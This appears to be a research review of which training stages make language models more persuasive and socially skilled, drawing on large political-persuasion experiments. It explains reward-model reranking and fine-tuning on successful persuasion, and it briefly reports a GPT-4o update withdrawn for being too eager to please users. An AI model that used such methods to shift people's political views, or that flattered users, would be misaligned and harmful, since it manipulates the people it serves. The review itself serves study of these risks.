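# Does pretraining scale or reasoning reinforcement learning drive social and persuasive skill in language models?

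## What are the training ingredients, and how can their effects be told apart?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in stages. A long first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. Later stages turn the network into an assistant. Since late 2024, many developers have added a stage that rewards the model for solving mathematics and programming problems after writing out its reasoning.

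The resulting models can also do things that look social, such as shifting people's political opinions, answering questions about a story character's false beliefs, haggling over prices and misleading opponents in games. It matters which training stage these skills come from. If they grow with pretraining, the size of the next training run will roughly predict them, and a law that attaches duties to large amounts of training compute will tend to cover the models that have them. If they come from training on reasoning problems, they will instead depend on compute that the usual formula leaves out.

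Besides pretraining scale and reasoning reinforcement learning, a third candidate is training on the social task itself, for instance by rewarding a model when it changes someone's opinion. A small model with that training might outperform a far larger one without it, in which case neither pretraining scale nor mathematical reasoning would be a good guide to a model's social skill.

### From text predictor to assistant

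In pretraining, the network reads a large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides model-building into pretraining and post-training, which it defines as all training outside pretraining. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

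Researchers measure the size of such a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. The standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token, plus about four to work out how each parameter should change. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is the figure Meta gives.

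Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) follows the usual convention and counts only the active parameters. A very large model can therefore take relatively little compute to pretrain. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Llama figure, even though Beam has more parameters in total.

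Developers now often add a shorter stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. So a "base model", the usual name for a model before post-training, may already have been trained to imitate reasoning.

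A pretrained model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The model still predicts the next token, but it now learns to imitate the replies in those conversations.

The next stage is learning from preferences. A judge compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which reply the judge would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score highly. For Llama 3, Meta used a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The judge can also be a language model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its reward models on 66,000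 pairs that another of its models had judged. Preference learning is the general-purpose stage closest to persuasion, because it rewards replies that a reader likes. It may therefore contribute to social skills that appear after post-training, even if nobody meant to teach them.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reasoning RL, short for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, replaces the judge with a test that has a definite result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run in detail. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning before it answered. A program then compared the final number with the known solution, or ran the submitted code against prepared tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

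An algorithm must then turn these rewards into changes to the weights. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method it replaced needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well the model could be expected to do. GRPO uses the other answers in the group as the yardstick:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

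Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its "advantage", which sets how strongly and in which direction the answer changes the weights. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages large departures from an earlier copy of the model.

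If only one of the 16 answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.9, because rarer successes get more weight. But if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group gives no signal about how to solve the problem. GRPO therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time, so its starting point depends on what the model can do after the earlier training stages.

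Within that range the gains can be large. DeepSeek's run raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run that used only 3,995 problems and raised the largest model's score on the same competition from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps.

Reinforcement learning runs are no longer a small addition to training compute. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, using at least 1.7 times as much chip-time as pretraining. Chip-time only roughly tracks the number of operations, because chips often do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when pretraining, but the formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the reinforcement learning entirely.

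The stages also do not always follow a single sequence. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own fine-tuning and GRPO run. It then used distillation, training a single model to match the specialists' outputs. The released model therefore has no earlier version that differs from it only in lacking reasoning RL.

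### Targeted training and thinking at the time of use

Targeted training applies the methods above to a social outcome. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format much like DeepSeek's, but they trained on questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe and want. That counts as targeted training in this report, although the same algorithm is used for mathematics. If it works, it shows that practice on questions about minds improves answers to such questions, but not whether practice on algebra also improves them, which is the question in this report's title.

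Reward-model reranking is a related technique that does not change the language model's weights. The language model drafts several replies, a second model (the reward model) predicts which will work best, and the system sends that one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations and used it to choose among 12 or 20 drafts at each turn.

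Thinking mode also takes effect when the model is used. A model in this mode writes out its reasoning before it answers, and some models let the user switch it off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, and the model, which was trained on replies of that form, goes straight to the answer. The weights are the same in both modes, but on AIME 2024 the largest Qwen3 model scores 85.7 with thinking on and 40.1 with it off.

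### The four skills and how researchers measure them

Of these skills, persuasion can be measured most directly. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let some of them talk with a model that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between the people who talked with the model and a control group who had no such conversation. If the first group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 percentage points. The control group matters because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

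Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including when their beliefs are false. In the classic test, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look when she returns. In second-order versions, the test-taker must say what one character thinks another believes. Tests of intention involve sarcasm, bluff or misunderstanding, and the test-taker must explain why a character said what they said. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reviews these tests and gives two conditions for a valid one. The mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, and the test-taker should not be able to pass by any method simpler than reasoning about minds.

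Machine benchmarks often fail the second condition. Zhong and colleagues audited eight and found shortcuts in four. On one of those four, a rule based on where the object was when a particular character left the scene gave the right answer 95% of the time. Belief questions that can be answered by tracking objects were the most vulnerable to shortcuts. Intention questions were much less vulnerable, so a gain on them is stronger evidence than a gain on those belief questions.

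Negotiation skill is usually measured by the share of the surplus a party gets. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60, a deal creates a surplus of 40 to divide. At a price of 70, the seller gets 10, or 25% of the surplus, and the buyer gets the other 75%. If talks fail, both get nothing. Failed talks have to be included in the average, because counting only completed deals would overstate the skill of a bargainer who drives away half of its partners.

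To deceive someone is to make them believe something false. Measuring deception therefore requires knowing what is true, what information the model had, and what the other party believed afterwards. A false statement alone is not enough to show deception, since the model may have been mistaken, and a true statement can deceive if it leads the listener to a false conclusion. Games with hidden roles or hidden cards are convenient because the experimenter knows the truth and the opponent's moves reveal what the opponent believed.

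For all four skills, and especially for deception, a model's capability (what it can do when it tries) differs from its propensity (what it tends to do). An experiment that instructs a model to be as persuasive as possible tests its capability. Propensity can be studied by measuring how often a model misleads users who never asked for deception.

Post-training can change what a model does by default without changing what it is able to do. Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests. If one of those requests were an instruction to deceive, a careless evaluator would score the refusal as a lack of skill. Fine-tuning might also make a model offer more evidence by default, which would look like a new ability even if the old model would have done the same when given a one-line instruction. A test score is therefore best read as a lower bound on capability,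 and a comparison between two models is more reliable when the experimenter has tried hard to get the best performance out of both.

### Comparisons that isolate an ingredient

Researchers can isolate the effect of pretraining by giving many base models identical post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for part of their 19-model persuasion study, fine-tuning open base models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Any differences between the resulting chatbots must then come from before fine-tuning, but not necessarily from compute alone. Two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, have nearly the same number of parameters, but Llama's pretraining used about five times the compute and different data. The relationship between scale and persuasion might also be steeper or flatter after heavy reinforcement learning than after light chat training.

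Released model families are poorly suited to isolating the effect of pretraining scale. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters and one of 30 billion, to imitate the family's two flagships. Comparing the finished Qwen3 models by size therefore mixes the effect of scale with the effect of this imitation training.

The easiest way to isolate the effect of a training step is to test one model before and after it. R1-Zero comes close to the ideal for reasoning RL, since DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no fine-tuning in between. But its answers were hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and were weak in areas such as writing, so a persuasion experiment with it would partly measure readability. The more polished DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on example conversations, then trained with reasoning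 RL, then fine-tuned again on data that included writing tasks, and then trained with more reinforcement learning using preference rewards. People often compare R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, but that comparison tests the combined effect of all these stages, and V3 had its own post-training from the same base model.

Olmo 3 is better suited to telling these effects apart because the Allen Institute released the checkpoints from every stage, along with a thinking model, a plain instruction-following model and several R1-Zero-style models, all descended from the same base models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used the checkpoints to trace how the models choose between risky options. The thinking and instruction-following versions choose differently, and the checkpoints suggest that much of this gap may already exist after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. If social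 skills develop in a similar way, the gains that studies find in "reasoning models" could come largely from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

A before-and-after test is even stronger when it also compares the training with another kind, since any extra practice might help. Zhong and colleagues started from the same models and gave them supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, or reinforcement learning without it. This design separates the effect of the reward from that of the reasoning.

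The easiest comparison is to switch thinking on and off in one model, but this does not isolate the effect of reasoning RL. Alibaba taught the flagship Qwen3 models their non-thinking mode after reasoning RL, so switching thinking off removes the written reasoning but keeps the changes that reasoning RL made to the weights. A model that is equally persuasive in both modes may still have become more persuasive through reasoning RL. If it is more persuasive with thinking on, the gain may not depend on reasoning RL, because a model without that training might also improve when told to work step by step. The non-thinking mode also had its own fine-tuning examples, including role-play and creative writing, so switching modes changes the learned style of reply as well. Many models do not allow thinking to be turned off completely. Of the models that de Haan and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's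 Claude did, and they warn that their comparisons are not perfectly controlled.

Comparisons between commercial models are weaker evidence than any of these, because they can show which model persuades best but give little indication of why. Two products from different companies differ in size, data, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all at once, and the companies publish few of the details. Even versions of the same product can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 percentage points in persuasive effect between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they took to be equal in scale.

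### When the ingredients interact

All of these designs are harder to interpret if the effect of one ingredient depends on how much of another the model received. There is good evidence that this happens for reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess to study the whole training process in miniature. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, predicted final performance well. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster under reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

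Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning (RL) can take a model beyond its base model. De Haan and colleagues accept an earlier finding that reasoning RL makes a model more efficient at reaching answers its base model could already reach, but adds no new kind of reasoning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the question in a controlled setting in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They found that RL reliably carried a skill over to new contexts, but only if pretraining had included at least a little exposure to those contexts. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

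The way to detect an interaction is to vary two ingredients together. With a small and a large base model, each tested with and without reasoning RL, the interaction is

(large with RL − large without) − (small with RL − small without).

If the result is zero, the two contributions add up, and it makes sense to ask which is bigger. If it is well above zero, part of the gain depends on having both ingredients. A study that applies reasoning RL to a single base model cannot distinguish these cases, and the effect it reports, even if real, may be larger or smaller on another base model.

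## Do larger pretrained models persuade people better?

Larger pretrained models are more persuasive on average, but each further gain takes far more compute than the one before. The best evidence comes from two projects that share several researchers. People read a single short message written by a model in one project and had a conversation with a model in the other. Each project gave open base models of many sizes the same fine-tuning to isolate the effect of pretraining.

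### One short message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. Twenty-two were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on the same 10,000 general-purpose instructions, without trying to make it persuasive. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were commercial models that they had to use unchanged.

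Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions, for a total of 720 messages. Participants read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with roughly 2.9 more points, based on an estimate of 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87).

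Returns diminish sharply on a curve like this. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and gaining another 2.9 would take a model with 700 billion. In direct comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B and Meta's Llama 2 13B were about as persuasive as the two commercial models, which the researchers conservatively assumed to have 300 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

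The true curve may flatten even faster than a logarithmic one. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared several shapes, and a log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off towards a ceiling, fit best. It did only modestly better than the logarithmic curve. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 with the log-logistic curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had called the result a scaling law in their 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. In the published paper, they dropped that name and added the comparison of curves.

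The benefit of model size also varied by topic. Messages about affirmative action had small effects that grew little with size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had larger effects that grew more. The average slope across the ten issues is therefore a rough guide to the slope for any one issue.

### Coherence as an explanation

To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues gave every message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with the human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set.

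Of the features measured, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect, while scores between 2.5 and 3 were associated with large gains. Both commercial models had perfect scores.

The researchers then adjusted for task completion, which effectively compares models of different sizes that are equally good at writing a coherent message on the assigned topic. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Larger models may still persuade better because they write more coherently. But if that is the only reason size helps, the gains end once a model is always coherent, and the best models of 2024 had already reached that point.

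This explanation is tentative. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and they could not assign size or coherence at random, so coherence may be a proxy for some other quality they did not measure. Size and coherence also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 24 models. A non-significant slope is compatible with a modest remaining effect of size. The preprint stated that size seemed to help *only* to the extent that it improved task completion, while the published version calls task completion a "potential mediator".

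### A conversation instead of a message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues let people argue back to the AI. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one.

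Participants answered three questions about a political issue before and after a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a model. The model was instructed to argue for a particular position using a strategy chosen at random from eight. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group also talked with an AI, but about a non-political topic such as cats, dogs or working from home. In the first experiment, some read a non-political message instead. The persuasive effect therefore excludes any change caused merely by chatting with an AI.

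The analysis of scale covers 17 models with no persuasion training. Their pretraining compute ranges from 7 × 10^21 FLOP to an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Ten are open models given the same fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The other seven, which their developers post-trained, are two chat models from Alibaba, four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o) and xAI's Grok-3.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across all 17 models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among the ten uniformly tuned models. It was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among the seven with their developers' post-training, so the data do not show whether scale helped in that group. These are the final published figures. The only difference from the preprint in this part of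 the results is the gap between the two groups' slopes, which changed from 1.41 points to 1.39.

### What a logarithmic slope means

For the uniformly tuned models in the first experiment, the fitted line is

persuasive effect ≈ 0.43 + 1.83 × log10(C / 10^21),

where C is pretraining compute in FLOP. For Llama 3 405B, C is about 3.6 × 10^25, the logarithm is 4.56, and the formula gives 8.8 points. The measured effect was 8.7.

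On such a line, each doubling of compute adds about 0.55 points, whatever the starting point. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP adds 1.83 points and takes 9 × 10^22 extra operations, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 adds the same gain but takes a thousand times as many extra operations. Persuasion can therefore increase with scale and have diminishing returns to scale on the same line, so the headline findings of the two projects conflict less than their wording suggests.

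The figure of 1.83 is the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale because every model behind it had the same post-training. With identical pretraining, Qwen1.5 72B moved people 6.3 points after the uniform fine-tuning and 8.7 points after Alibaba's own post-training. That difference of 2.4 points is larger than the fitted gain from ten times the compute.

Differences like this can easily hide the effect of scale among commercial models. Grok-3 had about twice the estimated compute of GPT-4.5 but was 1.5 points less persuasive. A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be much smaller than either, was more persuasive than both. The flat slope of 0.32 is therefore weak evidence that scale stops mattering after heavy post-training, because it could reflect which companies built the largest models and how they post-trained them.

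### How well the estimate holds up

The results for the ten uniformly tuned models in the first experiment allow some further checks.

| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 2.4 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 2.4 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.4 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
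| Qwen1.5 7B | 4 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 4 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 4.9 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 4 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.4 | 6.3 to 8.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 15 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |

Additional compute improves persuasion more for small models than for large ones. Persuasion rises by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute from Qwen1.5 0.5B to 7B, but by only about 1.4 points from there to Llama 3 405B. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared a flexible curve with a straight line, the curve predicted the uniformly tuned models slightly better, but they judged the advantage too small to justify abandoning the line. If the gains do shrink with scale, 1.83 is an average over the whole range and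 overstates how much more compute would improve a model that is already large.

Only one of the uniformly tuned models exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The two largest are also both Llamas and the five smallest are all Qwens, so part of the slope could reflect differences between Meta's and Alibaba's training data. A comparison within the Llama family avoids this problem, since its models were trained on about the same amount of text, and it shows an effect of similar size. From 8B to 405B, the gain is 2.0 points per tenfold increase in compute in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second, which used a different and much larger set of issues.

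Compute may not be the right measure of scale. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B took almost the same compute, because the Llama model was trained on nearly four times as much text, but the larger Qwen model was about two points more persuasive. In the single-message experiment, the number of parameters also predicted persuasion much better than the number of pretraining tokens. However, Llama 3 70B was 1.7 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5 72B, with slightly fewer parameters and five times as much text. Because these two comparisons conflict and the model families were trained on different data, nobody can yet tell how much of the gain comes from parameters and how much from text.

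Even the training compute of the commercial models is uncertain. The paper's main table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a table in the supplement lists it at 1.5 × 10^26, about four times as much. The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on statements by industry insiders that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Errors like these affect the slopes of 1.59 and 0.32 but not the slope of 1.83, because Meta and Alibaba published the sizes of their models and the amount of text they used.

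The participants were a convenience sample, which probably matters more for the size of the effects than for the comparison between models. When the researchers weighted the sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. Dropouts made little difference either: treating everyone who left early as unpersuaded gives slopes of 1.58, 1.83 and 0.29 (compared with 0.32 originally). A more serious limitation is that these people had agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, few people may want to discuss politics with an AI for nine minutes, and if larger models' advantage depends on long exchanges, it would shrink too.

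Finally, there may be a limit to how far one conversation can move a person, and the curve would flatten near it however capable the models became. A limit above 12 points remains possible, but it cannot explain why the uniformly tuned models level off at 8 or 9, because the later GPT-4o reached 11.8 with participants from the same source. The issues were different, but the older GPT-4o scored 8.4 in the first experiment and 8.6 in the third, so the two scales seem comparable.

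### Why conversation seems to reward scale more steadily

The average returns in the two projects are closer than they look, because one is measured against parameters and the other against compute. In the single-message experiment, ten times the parameters added 2.9 points. If the amount of training text stays the same, that takes ten times the compute, so the gain is also 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the text grows in proportion, compute rises a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase is half as large, about 1.45 points. The figure for conversations, 1.83 points, lies between the two.

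The results for single messages and conversations differ among larger models. With single messages, a 7-billion-parameter model could match the best commercial models of its time. In conversations, Qwen1.5 7B achieved 5.4 points, while Llama 3 405B achieved 8.7.

A likely reason is that writing a short message is easy. A model that writes 200 coherent words for the correct side has already done most of what the task requires. In a conversation, it must also keep track of what the other person has said and answer objections it could not have prepared for, so a better model has more room to stand out. Hackenburg and colleagues had already suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text could not bring out. A conversation also has room for more facts, and in the later experiments, strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to persuade more.

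Part of the contrast may instead come from the choice of models. The single-message experiment had no uniformly tuned model above 72 billion parameters, so its evidence about the largest models comes from two commercial products. Commercial models also show a nearly flat slope in conversations. If the researchers could have given a much larger base model the same fine-tuning in 2024, the curve for single messages might have kept rising a little longer.

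Studies disagree on whether conversation persuades better than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for conversation. GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points with a message and 2.9 points more in conversation, while GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9 points with a message and 3.6 more in conversation. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A proper test of whether scale affects the two formats differently would give the same uniformly tuned models both tasks, with the same issues and the same population. The existing projects differ in all of these, as well as in country.

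### Newer models

The largest models in these experiments date from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were the US minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition.

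In the first experiment, conversations with four of the models raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. Conversations with the models also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video the researchers had tested in an earlier study. That study used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

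The newer models seem to be more persuasive than the videos, but this comparison cannot show that pretraining scale is the cause, because it covers commercial products and has no compute figures. Persuasiveness varied by developer, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, and it is unclear whether model size played a part.

The results also cannot be placed on the earlier curve, because they measure the change in the share of people who support a policy, while the curve measures the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. If many people start just below the dividing line for support, a small shift in their views can produce a large change in the share. Extending the curve would require open base models larger than Llama 3 405B, with the same fine-tuning and questions as before.

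## How much does post-training add to persuasion?

Post-training aimed at persuasion can add about as much persuasiveness as a fiftyfold increase in pretraining compute, at least for a small open model. Most of the evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation experiments, which also measured the effect of scale. Their most successful method chose among replies the model could already write, and it helped commercial models much less. There is weaker evidence that training a model's weights on successful persuasion helps.

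### Imitating success and selecting replies

The first experiment produced transcripts of many thousands of conversations and a record of how far each participant's opinion had moved. The researchers used this data in two ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trained Llama 3.1 8B and 405B to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Reward-model reranking used a copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict from the dialogue so far how much the person's opinion would change. This reward model chose among 12 drafts at each turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third. Reranking only makes the persuading model more likely to send its better drafts, any of which it might have sent anyway.

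A simplified calculation shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with how persuasive the drafts really are. Sending the top-scoring draft out of k then improves the average reply by

gain ≈ ρ × σ × m(k),

where m(k) is the average highest value in k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight drafts add only about 15%. The quality of the scorer and the variety of the drafts matter more.

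The second experiment tested each Llama model in four versions: with fine-tuning, with reranking, with both and with neither. Across the two models, reranking added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23). Neither method detectably changed the effect of the other.

It is not clear why imitation failed. Large changes of opinion may often depend more on the participant or the topic than on the model's arguments. If so, selecting the most persuasive conversations partly selects the most persuadable people, and the model learns to copy whatever those people happened to read. The reward model instead learned to predict how much opinions changed, so it could learn from weak conversations as well as strong ones.

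### Reranking compared with scale

Llama 3.1 405B took about 51 times as much pretraining compute as Llama 3.1 8B, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude. At the 1.83 points per tenfold increase that the researchers found among uniformly tuned models, this is worth

1.83 × log10(3.79 × 10^25 / 7.49 × 10^23) ≈ 1.83 × 1.70 ≈ 3.1 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that reranking alone raised the 8B model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That gain is close to what the slope predicts for moving from the 8B to the 405B Llama model. The measured gap between the two models in this experiment was smaller, at about 2.2 points, so the 8B model with reranking did about as well as the 405B model without it, and perhaps slightly better. The 405B model probably gained less from reranking, between 1 and 2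 points, since the average gain for the pair was 2.32.

However, the small model had help from a large one, a version of GPT-4o that scored every draft at every turn. Even without the scoring, writing 12 drafts with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as writing one reply with a 96-billion-parameter model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That is plausible, because OpenAI sells access to fine-tuning, but such people would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. The experiments do not show whether a small reward model would work as well.

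The researchers also suggest that reranking could achieve more than it did here, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model could not choose between, say, a story and a list of statistics, and drafts written under different strategies would have varied more.

### Why commercial models gained less

Reranking did little for models that their developers had already post-trained. In the second experiment, its average effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was −0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the third, it added 0.80 points across GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. The weighted average of the two effects is 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8.

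The researchers suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent. If all 12 drafts make nearly the same argument, σ in the formula above is small and even a perfect scorer has little to choose from. The scorer, a reward model built from GPT-4o, may also be better at recognising a weak reply from an 8-billion-parameter model than at ranking several strong replies from GPT-4.5. In either case, the gain of 2.32 points is a poor guide to what the same method would add to a leading commercial model.

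### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest post-training effect in the project may have come from OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o, whose March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. Across all 17 models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a 3.50-point gain would take about 160 times as much compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training. That is plausible, but the versions may differ in other ways. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that a January 2025 update moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The later version was therefore trained on newer text, which could explain some of its advantage.

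Even if post-training explains the whole gap, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which step was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), updates to GPT-4o often combine many small changes that the company has tested separately. Reinforcement learning alone combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Outsiders don't have the intermediate versions of the model and don't know how much weight each signal gets.

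Even OpenAI can find it hard to tell which part of training caused a behavior. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. This update came after the version in the persuasion experiment, so it cannot explain the 3.50 points, but it suggests that the effect of one training step can depend on the others.

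In its release notes, OpenAI described the March version as better at following detailed instructions and clearer in its communication, and did not mention persuasion. The March version's persuasive advantage over the August version was largest when the researchers instructed both to argue with facts and evidence. The newer model may have followed that instruction more thoroughly. If so, ordinary post-training for helpfulness made the model more persuasive without anyone rewarding persuasion.

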